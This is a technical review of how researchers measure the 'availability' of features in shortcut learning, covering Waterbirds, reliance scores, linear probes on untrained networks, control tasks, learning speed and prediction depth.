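# Measuring feature availability: decodability, extractability, complexity and signal strength

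## What it means for a feature to be available to a network

Feature availability is how easily a neural network can extract a property of its input and use it to make decisions. The idea comes from research on shortcut learning, the tendency of networks to rely on cues that predict the labels in the training data but fail elsewhere. In a set of labelled images or texts, several properties usually predict the label, and a network may not learn to use the most reliable one. Researchers often explain this by saying that the property it used was more available. They measure availability in many ways, from the number of pixels a property occupies to the length of the shortest program that computes it, and these measures are not equivalent.

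### A network that follows the background

A standard test case is Waterbirds, an artificial set of photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by combining pictures of birds with pictures of landscapes. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), gulls, pelicans, mallards and similar species count as waterbirds, all other species count as landbirds, and the backgrounds show either water (ocean and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background, while in the test images each type is split evenly between water and land.

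Sagawa and colleagues had 4,795 training images, of which only 56 showed a waterbird on land. They trained ResNet50, an image classifier, until it labelled every training image correctly. Its accuracy was 97.3% on new images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

Newer networks have the same weakness. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, trained simple classifiers on top of CLIP and SigLIP 2, two networks that learned from pairs of images and captions. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 61.6% and 67.4%, and fell to 24.5% and 21.9% when every bird in the training data stood on its matching background. Their method, which first retrains the network to represent a bird the same way whatever is behind it, exceeded 90% in all these conditions. The images therefore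 contain enough information about the bird, but the ordinary networks fail to use it.

In principle, a network could also have low accuracy on a rare combination because it has seen few examples of it. Swapping the background is a more direct test. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) replaces each bird's background with one of the opposite type without changing the bird's pixels, so any change in the network's decision must come from the background.

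### Basic terms

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and, in most networks, applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The results are the layer's activations. The weights start at random values or, in a "pretrained" network, at values learned from other data. During training, the network repeatedly classifies a batch of images, a loss function scores its errors, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nothing in this procedure specifies which property of the images the network should use. To find out what the activations contain, researchers freeze the weights and train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts some property from the activations. A linear probe can only compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold,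 and the accuracy it reaches is the property's decodability. High decodability means that the information is present in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it to make its own decisions.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) adopts a broad definition from earlier work, in which a feature is any function that turns an input into a single number marking the presence or absence of some attribute. In Waterbirds, background type is a feature, with +1 for water and −1 for land, and so is bird type. A feature's predictivity is the share of training examples in which its sign agrees with the label. The background has a predictivity of 0.95, and bird type has a predictivity of 1 because it defines the label.

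The core feature is the one that the designer wants the network to use, which in Waterbirds is the bird. A shortcut feature is an easier one that also predicts the training labels but may fail on new data, such as the background in Waterbirds. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in use: a feature that stops working when the data change, one whose link to the label is not causal, and one that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a statistical definition, in which a spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but only during training. Waterbirds fits this last definition badly. The type of bird determines the label, so the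 background adds no information even in the training data, and a learner that could easily identify the bird type would gain nothing from using the background. The statistics of the two features therefore do not explain why networks use the background anyway.

Reliance is the extent to which a trained network's decisions follow a feature. Accuracy on ordinary bird images reveals little about reliance, because the bird and the background usually point to the same label. In a conflict test, the researcher presents inputs on which two features point to different labels and records which feature the network's decision follows. In a suppression test, the researcher makes one feature uninformative and records how much accuracy the network loses.

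The two kinds of test can disagree. In a conflict test by Geirhos and colleagues, networks saw images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and they mostly chose the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture also covered the background, so networks might have followed it because it was more salient, not because it mattered more in ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they suppressed texture by smoothing the images, and 28% when they destroyed local shape by shuffling small patches. A preference in a conflict test therefore holds for the strengths the two features had in that test and may not carry over to other images.

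### Availability and the reliance score

The term "availability" in its present sense comes from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), where it means whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than a purely statistical account would predict. More loosely, an available feature is one that a network can easily extract and use. The comparison with a statistical account matters because some reliance on a shortcut can be justified. When two imperfect features both carry information about the label, the best possible classifier will often give some weight to the weaker one.

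To make the comparison exact, Hermann and colleagues generate artificial data. Each example has a label y, equal to +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut feature and one for the core feature. Given the label, each hidden number follows a bell curve with variance 1 and mean yμ. The value of μ fixes the feature's predictivity ρ:

ρ = ½ (1 + erf(μ/√2))

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under the bell curve. A μ of about 1.28 yields a predictivity of 0.9. A separate step places the two numbers in a longer input vector, for instance at different scales, which varies their availability without changing their predictivity.

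After training, they test the network on 900 inputs that form an even grid of 30 shortcut values by 30 core values. For each test input, let d be the network's decision, s the sign of the shortcut feature and c the sign of the core feature. With n test inputs, the reliance score is

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ d·s| − |Σ d·c| )

The paper gives the range of this score as −1 to +1, where +1 means that decisions follow only the shortcut and −1 that they follow only the core feature. Whether the formula has that range depends on how the decisions are coded, which neither the main text nor the appendix on the score (C.1) specifies. If decisions are coded as −1 or +1, like the labels in the artificial data, a network that followed only the shortcut would score 2. The formula gives the stated range if decisions are coded as 0 or 1 and the grid is balanced, or if they are coded as −1 or +1 and the factor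 is 1/n.

In this invented example of the arithmetic, decisions are coded 0 and 1, and the grid has four quadrants of 225 inputs each. In two quadrants the features agree, and the network makes the decision that both indicate. In each of the other two, the features conflict, and the network follows the shortcut on 180 of the 225 inputs.

- Where both features are positive, all 225 decisions are 1. Where both are negative, all are 0 and add nothing to either sum.
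- Where only the shortcut is positive, 180 decisions are 1. Where only the core feature is positive, 45 are.
- The shortcut sum is 225 + 180 − 45 = 360 and the core sum is 225 − 180 + 45 = 90.
- The reliance score is (2/900) × (360 − 90) = 0.6.

In a case like this, the score is the share of conflicts that the shortcut wins minus the share that the core feature wins, or 0.8 − 0.2. A score of zero is ambiguous because a network can get it either by weighing the two features equally or by ignoring both.

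The shortcut bias compares the network with the best possible classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

For these data, Hermann and colleagues obtain the optimal classifier by linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that finds the best straight boundary between two bell-shaped clouds of points. If that classifier followed the shortcut in 40% of the conflicts, its reliance would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the network in the example would have a shortcut bias of 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8. The paper says the bias also ranges from −1 to +1. This is true when the two features are equally predictive, because the optimal classifier then scores zero, but in other cases the difference between the two scores can fall outside that range. A positive bias means the network uses the shortcut more than predictivity and correlation warrant.

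### The circularity problem

Availability can explain a network's shortcut bias only if it is defined separately from that bias. Suppose a network overuses the background, and we infer that the background must be more available. If "available" means only "what the network ends up using", then saying that the network used the background because it was available just means that it used the background because it used it, and no evidence could show that explanation to be false.

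Hermann and colleagues sometimes use availability to predict reliance and sometimes infer it from reliance. In their artificial data, they set the presumed availability of each feature and then observe reliance, so the results could have contradicted their presumption. With Waterbirds, they find that the network is more sensitive to the background than an optimal classifier would be. Predictivity cannot explain the excess, so they conclude that the background is more available than the bird. On its own, this conclusion only gives the excess another name. It becomes informative because they also show that, when they shrink the background or remove parts of it, the network's decisions follow the bird more often on images where the two conflict.

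Li and colleagues' definition of a shortcut has a similar limit, in that it is a sound way to describe a trained network but cannot predict which feature a new network will use. They count one feature as a shortcut relative to another if the trained network makes more errors of a certain kind on pairs of inputs where the two features conflict. They prove from this definition that some shortcut exists whenever a core feature exists and the network's accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1.

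A measure of availability can explain why a network relies on a feature only if researchers can obtain the measure without checking whether the network relies on that feature. They can set availability by design, compute it from the data or the untrained network, or estimate it in one experiment and use it to predict the outcome of another.

### What the measures depend on

The existing measures differ in what a researcher must have in hand to compute them.

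| The measure depends on | Examples | When a researcher can take it |
|---|---|---|
| The input alone | Amplitude, the scale at which a feature enters the input; pixel footprint, the share of an image's pixels that carry it | Before training |
| The rule alone | Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the feature; the number of bits in a parity | Before training, often only as an estimate |
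| The network at initialization | Linear decodability from untrained or pretrained activations; kernel alignment | Before training on the task |
| The learning process | Speed of learning; description length, the number of bits needed to send a feature's labels to someone who has the inputs or their activations | During training of the network or of a probe |
| The finished network | Decodability after training; usable information, the part of the information about a feature that a restricted family of decoders can recover | After training |

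A parity feature indicates whether an odd number of chosen bits are on. Paren uses it as a test case because parities over more bits are harder to learn. Kernel alignment is based on the tangent kernel, a similarity between inputs that is computed from the network's gradients and governs how fast the network learns each pattern of labels. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) defines availability as the degree to which a feature's labels line up with the patterns that the kernel makes the network learn fastest.

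Some cases fit more than one of these categories. A pretrained network is finished for its earlier data but is the starting point for a new task. The kernel at initialization depends on both the network and the training inputs. Circularity is the greatest danger for measures taken on the finished network, because training on the task may itself make the feature the network uses easier to read.

### Four criteria

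A measure of availability should first be independent of predictivity. If it rises whenever a feature agrees with the label more often, it cannot show what availability contributes. Hermann and colleagues make this objection to the earlier feature "strength" measure of Pezeshki and colleagues, which combines availability and predictivity. The two are hard to separate because both can depend on the sizes of clusters in the training data. Lim and colleagues show that a linear network learns faster along directions that belong to larger clusters of training examples, and in a dataset like Waterbirds the cluster sizes also determine how predictive the background is.

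A feature's availability depends on the network and how it is trained, so a measure of availability should be sensitive to architecture. Hermann and colleagues found little shortcut bias in linear networks and a clear bias once they added a single nonlinear hidden layer. Paren compared Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with plain multilayer networks on parity features. The Transformers coped better with noisy features, while the plain networks, given more data, coped better with complex ones. But the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not be the whole cause. In experiments on coloured digits, Li and colleagues also saw less shortcut bias with smaller batches. A measure that depends only on the input or only on the rule gives the same value for all these networks.

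A measure can be used outside artificial data only if it is practical to compute. Measuring reliance directly takes a lot of computation, and Hermann and colleagues trained at least 500 networks for each way of altering the background. A measure taken beforehand is useful in practice if it avoids most of that training. Some definitions are hard to apply at all. One equates simplicity with the smallest number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes, which Paren notes is difficult to count beyond toy examples.

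The last and most important criterion is forecasting power. A good measure, taken in advance, should rank equally predictive features by how much trained networks rely on them. It should also indicate how much more predictive a less available feature must be before a network prefers it. Paren expects the various notions of simplicity to be highly correlated, except on carefully constructed functions, because they all reflect the information needed to describe a function. If so, the choice of measure would matter little in practice, and the easiest to compute would be enough. Researchers can test this expectation on features that the measures rank differently.

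## Linear decodability from an untrained or pretrained network

Linear decodability avoids the circularity problem if researchers measure it before the network trains on the task and comes to rely on any feature. Researchers who use this measure assume that if a weighted sum of the starting activations already picks out a feature, gradient descent needs to change the network only slightly before the network can use it.

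### Fitting a probe to a frozen network

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared a linear probe to a thermometer, because it takes a reading at one layer without changing the network. To compare several features, a researcher works through these steps:

1. Freeze the network at its starting weights, random or pretrained, and choose a layer.
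2. Run a set of inputs through the network and record the layer's activations for each input.
3. Label the inputs with the values of one feature, such as colour, and train a probe to predict those values from the activations.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on a separate set of inputs and compare it with chance, the accuracy of guessing.
5. Do the same for every other feature, with the same layer and the same inputs.

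If the feature has D possible values and h is the list of activations, the probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W holds one row of weights and b holds one constant for each value, and the softmax function turns the D results into probabilities. Training changes only W and b to minimize the average of −log p for the correct value. Gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum of this loss. Chance accuracy is 1/D when all values are equally common. For a continuous feature, such as an object's position, researchers instead fit a linear regression and report R², the share of the feature's variance that the regression predicts.

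In the Waterbirds training images, a probe for bird type could reach 95% accuracy by using only the background, and its score would then reflect how well the background predicts bird type. Fitting and testing the probe on images in which the features vary independently prevents its score from depending on how well each feature predicts the task label.

An untrained network is also only one random draw of the weights. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks for brain recordings, probe scores from two random draws of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 in the worst case (0.857 against 0.741). When two features have similar scores, researchers need several draws to rank them.

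### Why random layers already carry information

A layer cannot add information about the input, but it can change how easily a linear probe reads that information. Consider two bits, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Their XOR is 1 when exactly one of them is on, and no weighted sum of the two bits, compared with a threshold, can compute it. Now suppose that a layer contains a unit u whose output is x₁ + x₂ − 1 when that number is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

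XOR = x₁ + x₂ − 2u

and a linear probe that receives x₁, x₂ and u can read the XOR exactly. A random layer is unlikely to contain this very unit. But its units all bend at different places, and a weighted sum of many bent functions can approximate a wide range of other functions.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state the general result. Let f(x) be the activations of a random layer and z(x) a feature that is smooth in a certain technical sense. For any error ε and any probability δ, a wide enough layer has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a linear readout W for which the average of ‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² is at most ε. In their simulation, the input encoded two hidden numbers through 256 random cosine functions. A linear probe on an untrained network recovered both almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. Alain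 and Bengio had observed a similar effect in a small network for handwritten digits, whose untrained layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, mostly at the first nonlinear step.

This result also implies that every smooth feature would get a nearly perfect score in a sufficiently wide random layer. Untrained decodability can rank such features only because real layers have limited width and probes are trained on limited data.

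### Colour, shape and texture

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) reports the main test of untrained decodability as a forecast. They made two sets of images in which they controlled every feature. Each Trifeature image shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination at varying positions and angles. Each Navon image shows a large letter built from small copies of another letter, so the large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture.

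They used AlexNet and ResNet-50, two image classifiers whose convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the image. In AlexNet, they placed probes on the last convolutional layer and on the two fully connected layers that follow it, where every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer. In ResNet-50, they placed probes just before and just after the network averages its activations over the image. For each probe, they tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy.

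In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest Trifeature property to decode, followed by shape and then texture. This order held in both networks and in all three AlexNet layers. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50, where chance was 14.3% because seven colours were in use. With the Navon images, probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified both shape and texture with more than 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%.

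Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two of the three features predicted the label perfectly and the third was irrelevant. After training, colour was far more decodable than shape when those two were the predictive features, and shape was far more decodable than texture when those two were. Both results match the ranking in untrained networks and held in AlexNet and ResNet-50. In some layers, the less decodable feature of the pair was less decodable than before training, even though it predicted every label.

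This evidence is encouraging but limited. The experiment covers two pairs of features, and random guessing would predict both outcomes correctly a quarter of the time. It also measured decodability after training rather than reliance, and a feature that starts out easy to decode might stay that way without the network using it. The changes during training are more informative than the final levels. When only one feature predicted the label, its decodability rose unless it was already perfect, while the decodability of the irrelevant features fell but stayed above chance. In a redundant pair, the losing feature also became less decodable, which suggests that the network treated it much like an irrelevant one.

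### A simple feature against a more predictive one

A second experiment by Hermann and Lampinen measured reliance directly. Each input was a string of 32 bits. The first 16 carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and the other 16 carried a hard one, the XOR of two of the bits. For each example, they picked a label, decided separately for each half whether its feature would agree with the label, and drew random bits to match. The hard feature's predictivity was always 0.9, while the easy feature's ranged from 0.5 to 1. They trained a plain network with four hidden layers on 256 examples, then tested its reliance on each feature with inputs that made the other feature uninformative.

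When the easy feature had low predictivity, the network relied on the XOR. When the easy feature's predictivity reached 0.8, the network preferred it, although the XOR was still the better predictor at 0.9. Predictivity alone cannot justify this choice. When the two features conflict, the XOR is right with a relative weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the easy feature is right with a relative weight of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The XOR is therefore right in 0.18/0.26, or about 69%, of conflicts, so the best classifier that had access to both features would follow the XOR in every conflict.

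Decodability before training predicted the preference. A probe on the untrained network's last hidden layer decoded the easy feature with about 75% accuracy, where chance is 50%, but could not decode the XOR above chance. This gap arises partly because 32 bits form 496 pairs, each with its own XOR, while the last hidden layer has only 64 activations. For random bits, these XORs are uncorrelated, so a linear readout of 64 activations can explain on average at most 64/496, or 13%, of their variance.

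The two scores rank the features correctly, but they do not show how much more predictive the XOR would have needed to be to win. Scores of 75% and 50% do not imply that a predictivity of 0.8 is enough to beat 0.9.

Decodability after training was less informative. The easy feature remained fairly decodable even when it had no relation to the label. The XOR was reliably decodable only in networks that used it, and probes with a hidden layer recovered it only slightly better. A researcher who used probes on the trained networks to infer which features they relied on would therefore overestimate their reliance on the easy feature.

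### Readability before fine-tuning in language models

The same measurement works on a pretrained network. Mehri and Schütze applied it to language models in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (October 2026). They took relations from the models' pretraining data, such as the continent of each place, and replaced each distinct answer with a random animal name. If Europe became "crab", the new answer for Paris was "crab". They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on some of the places, without mentioning the continents, and tested it on the rest. A model that had connected the animals with continents could answer "crab" for Munich, but one that had only memorized the list could not.

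Before fine-tuning, their probe read the original answer, here the continent, from the model's activations at the end of the place name. They first reduced the activations to the 16 directions of greatest variation, and chose the layer by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data for testing. They scored the probe by its accuracy on places outside its training data, averaged with equal weight for each answer, minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

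The study covered 70 relations and eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, the correlation across relations between the probe's score and the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new subjects was between 0.87 and 0.92. Some relations might score well on both measures for simpler reasons, so Mehri and Schütze controlled for how accurately the model recalled the original answers, how many answers and training subjects the relation had, and how often the subjects appeared in a large collection of pretraining text. With all four controls, the correlation was still between 0.70 and 0.82.

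Recall alone was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for the probe's score. The fine-tuned models' mistakes also resembled the probe's. Mehri and Schütze translated each mistake back into an original answer and divided the credit for it equally among the possible explanations that included that answer. The probe's top three choices for the subject received credit for 21.5% of the mistakes, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the mistakes among subjects. The pretrained model's own top three answers received credit for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

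In each of Mehri and Schütze's tasks, however, a single relation determined the answer, so its predictivity was 1 and two features never competed for the same label. The main alternative to using that relation was to memorize every subject. Every model learned its training subjects perfectly, and the models differed only in how well they extended the pattern to new ones. The correlation therefore indicates how well a model can build on a readable feature when that feature alone determines the answer, not whether the model would choose it over another equally predictive feature. The same materials could be used to test that choice, since six of the relations, including region and population band, describe the same pool of 300 towns. Researchers could train a model on towns whose region and population band imply the same label, then test it on towns where they conflict.

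The study is also correlational. Mehri and Schütze compared relations that already differed in readability, so some property outside their four controls could have influenced both measurements.

### Ceilings, layers and width

Decoding accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so two features that both reach it will tie, even if the network relies much more on one than the other. Colour already reached 100% in Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks, so accuracy could not have distinguished it from another perfectly decodable feature.

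*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar problem in the language model OLMo-2 1B. A probe that separated morally loaded sentences from neutral ones reached about 95% accuracy by training step 4,000 and stayed near that level until step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson proposes adding random noise to the activations and recording the smallest amount that pushes the probe's accuracy below 60%. In one comparison, three fine-tuned versions of the model had peak probe accuracies of 74% to 75%, but their average noise tolerance ranged from 5.63 to 7.38.

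Measured noise tolerance depends on the scale of the activations, which are about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones. The same noise therefore disturbs late layers proportionally less, and they appeared 7 to 15 times more robust until Reblitz-Richardson adjusted for scale, which reduced the ratio to about 2. The experiments compare stages of training, layers and training texts, so they do not establish whether noise tolerance predicts which of two features a network will use. Description length, another remedy for the ceiling, also accounts for how much data the probe needs.

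Decodability also depends on the layer. In the untrained AlexNet, it fell from the last convolutional layer to the fully connected ones. Depth may not be the cause, because the layers also differed greatly in width. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 9,216 activations, while Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed the next two layers to 29 each for the Trifeature images. They left open how this width affects decodability. The three features kept the same order across these layers, but the gaps between them changed in size, and features with closer scores might change places.

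Even at a fixed layer and width, the score depends on how the researcher fits the probe. Kutluozen and colleagues measured how well linear probes predicted the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes from the 768 activations of DINOv3, an image network. The average R² was 0.88 for the pretrained network and 0.33 for an untrained copy. The probes used a fixed penalty on large weights, which lowers the scores of features that produce only small variations in the activations. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation instead, the untrained network's score doubled to 0.66, so an untrained score is hard to interpret without knowing the penalty.

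*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) instead recommends choosing the penalty for which changing the activations along the probe's direction has the expected effect on the network's output. This requires a network that already uses the feature, so it does not work for an untrained one.

A feature can be perfectly decodable while accounting for very little of the variation in a layer's activations. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also predicted the activations from the features and measured how much of the activations' variance the features explained. In DINOv3, object positions explained 18% of the variance after pretraining and 2% before. The two regressions can also give different rankings of how well networks represent the features. From the smallest to the largest version of DINOv3, the R² for predicting features from activations rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the R² for predicting activations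 from features fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

In the language model experiments, Mehri and Schütze kept only the 16 directions in which the activations varied most, which excluded answers that were readable only from faint variations. Their high correlations therefore support readability from the most prominent directions, which is a narrower measure than linear decodability in general.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

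A probe with enough weights can learn a task even when the network's activations do little to make it easier. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

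| Probe and activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo's first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 20 points on the control task. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although they too can memorize a great deal. The untrained layer came within a point of ELMo's trained layers on the real task, but its lower selectivity suggests that the probe relied more on recognizing individual words. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe, like a network, can use word identity as a shortcut.

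The control task assumes that random labels cannot be present in the activations, so all the accuracy on them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after finding that selectivity ranked its probes in the opposite order from its other tests. A layer that preserves the identity of each word does make the control task easier, and a high control score is then partly due to the layer.

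The objection that the probe itself learns the task matters less when the aim is to measure availability. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether ELMo had learned grammar, and a probe's own learning would confound the answer. A researcher measuring availability wants to know how easily further training could pick out a feature, and an ordinary classifier ends in a linear layer much like a probe. A control task is still a useful baseline. With Trifeature images, for instance, a researcher could sort the combinations of shape, texture and colour into seven arbitrary groups and train a probe to predict the group. If this probe did nearly as well as the probe for shape, shape would be hardly more available than an arbitrary grouping.

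### An untrained network that matches the trained one

Untrained networks can also match trained ones on the features that seem most relevant to the task. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) examined SynFlowNet, a network that assembles molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients, in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*. It had been trained with a reward for molecules that scored high on drug-likeness. They fitted linear probes for eleven chemical properties to its activations for 32,054 molecules, then did the same with an untrained network of the same design.

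For every property, probes on the untrained network scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained one. For drug-likeness, the R² was 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, so memorization does not explain the scores. The researchers used only one random initialization, but the gap for drug-likeness is so small that other initializations would probably not change the conclusion. Training did change the network's behaviour, since only the trained version generates molecules with high rewards, but the probe scores did not reflect that change.

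Molecular size had an R² of 0.996 in the trained network, far above drug-likeness, even though the reward measured drug-likeness. Being the most decodable property therefore doesn't show that size mattered most to the network. Drug-likeness depends partly on size, so the network may well use both, but decodability cannot separate their contributions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for comparing a trained network with a randomized network of the same design, not only with chance. This is the right baseline for a claim about what a network learned in training. For a forecast made before training, the untrained network's score is itself the measurement, so chance remains the natural comparison.

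It also helps to fit a probe to the raw input, to separate what the network contributes from what is already easy to decode from the input. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) recommends both comparisons. In its experiments, several properties of a number's digits were as decodable from a random network as from a trained one, because they can be decoded from any representation that preserves each digit's position. The leading digit of a calculation's result, which depends on several digits at once, was more decodable from the trained network, and its decodability kept rising long after the network had learned to generalize.

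## Speed of learning and alignment with the tangent kernel

Decodability before training describes only the network's initial state. Other measures track the network during training, and a feature counts as available if the network learns it early. The order of learning matters because once a network classifies most examples correctly with one feature, those examples contribute little to gradient descent's weight updates, so the network learns a second feature more slowly.

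### Time to learn a feature

The most direct measure is the number of training steps a network needs to learn a feature that determines the label by itself. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built datasets for measuring this with and without a competing feature. Each input is a string of bits. One group of bits determines the core feature, which always equals the label, another group determines the shortcut, and the rest are noise. When the shortcut's predictivity ρ is 0.5, it carries no information about the label, so the network in effect learns the core feature alone. Qiu et al. counted the training epochs until the network's decisions on balanced inputs had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy.

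This time was longer when the shortcut was informative. Simpler shortcuts generally caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature slowed the network down. The delay stayed small until ρ passed a threshold, then rose sharply.

Part of this delay follows from a short calculation. Suppose that one part of the network already uses the shortcut as well as possible, so it assigns probability ρ to the label that the shortcut indicates. On the share ρ of examples where the shortcut is right, the remaining error is 1 − ρ. On the share 1 − ρ where it is wrong, the error is ρ. The average is 2ρ(1 − ρ), compared with ½ for a network that has learned nothing, so the gradient towards the core feature shrinks by a factor of

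4ρ(1 − ρ)

This is 0.36 for a predictivity of 0.9 and 0.04 for 0.99. Even at 0.99, Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

A feature's learning time in isolation can therefore poorly predict when the network learns it in competition. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a network with one hidden layer. The label is the XOR of two bits, and the shortcut is a third bit. At first, both features grow at a similar percentage rate, but the shortcut gets a much larger initial increase. It soon accounts for most of the output, and the XOR almost stops growing. If the shortcut's predictivity is close enough to 1, then after about as many steps as the network would need to learn the XOR alone, it still follows the shortcut in nearly every case where the two conflict.

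When the shortcut is less predictive, learning it first does not guarantee that it stays dominant. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with 100-bit inputs, several hidden units learned the XOR around step 500, and the XOR then overtook the shortcut, which remained in other units. How long a feature keeps the advantage of being learned first depends on how often it is wrong.

Speed in competition also depends on predictivity from the first steps. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove that a feature's early contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared magnitude in the input multiplied by its correlation with the label. When they trained a small image classifier on coloured digits, its output depended almost entirely on colour until the second epoch. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations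 with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition, in which the network learns the shortcut faster if

βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

Here βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and core features, and α reflects how often the shortcut agrees with the label. If α is 0.95, the shortcut must be at least 1.11 times as strong as the core feature to be learned faster. A researcher who sees a network learn colour first in such data cannot tell whether colour is easy to learn or merely well correlated with the label. Training a separate network on each feature, with that feature as the label, avoids this problem because every feature then has a predictivity of 1.

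### Decodability at early checkpoints

Researchers can also measure how early a feature becomes decodable by fitting a linear probe to each checkpoint saved during training. Qiu and colleagues did this by refitting the network's last layer to each feature in turn, on data in which the core and shortcut features were independent.

Whether the network learned the shortcut first depended on the kind of feature. When the shortcut was a parity of 4 bits and the core feature was a parity of 10 bits, the network learned the shortcut in a distinct early phase. Other experiments used staircase functions, which add up a series of terms (the first bit, the product of the first two, the product of the first three, and so on) and output whether the total is at least zero. Networks learn these terms one after another. When the shortcut was a 7-bit staircase and the core feature was a 14-bit one, the network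 learned parts of both at the same time, so no early checkpoint contained only the shortcut.

This overlap matters in practice for methods such as Just Train Twice, which train a network briefly and use its errors to find the examples on which the shortcut fails. This worked well on the parity data. On the staircase data, the intersection of the selected examples and those on which the shortcut actually failed was never more than half the size of their union.

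Later checkpoints are less informative about availability, because decodability by then reflects how useful the shortcut was during training as well as how easily the network learned it. A highly predictive shortcut stayed decodable long after the network had learned the core feature, but when the shortcut's predictivity was about 0.6, its decodability rose and then fell.

### Prediction depth

A third measure uses layers instead of training steps. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, define the prediction depth of an example as the layer at which the network's decision about it settles. After each layer, they find the 30 training examples whose activations are closest to the example's and take the most common class among them. The prediction depth is the first layer at which this class matches the network's final decision and continues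 to match it at every later layer. If the classes from layer 0 (the raw input) onward are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog and dog, and the network decides on dog, the depth is 3.

Baldock and colleagues compared prediction depth with learning time, the training step after which the network's decision about an example no longer changes. In four image datasets and three kinds of network, examples with a lower prediction depth were learned earlier on average. Prediction depth can therefore serve as a rough substitute for learning time when only the finished network is available.

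Prediction depth is defined for individual examples, so Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, obtained a value for each feature by training on it separately and averaging the depth over the images. They then stacked pairs of small pictures, with the shortcut on top and the core feature below, so that each picture predicted the label perfectly during training. To test how much a ResNet-18 relied on the shortcut, they blanked out the top picture and measured the network's accuracy with the bottom one alone, where chance is 50%.

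| Shortcut (mean depth) | Core feature (mean depth) | Accuracy with core feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 50.75% |
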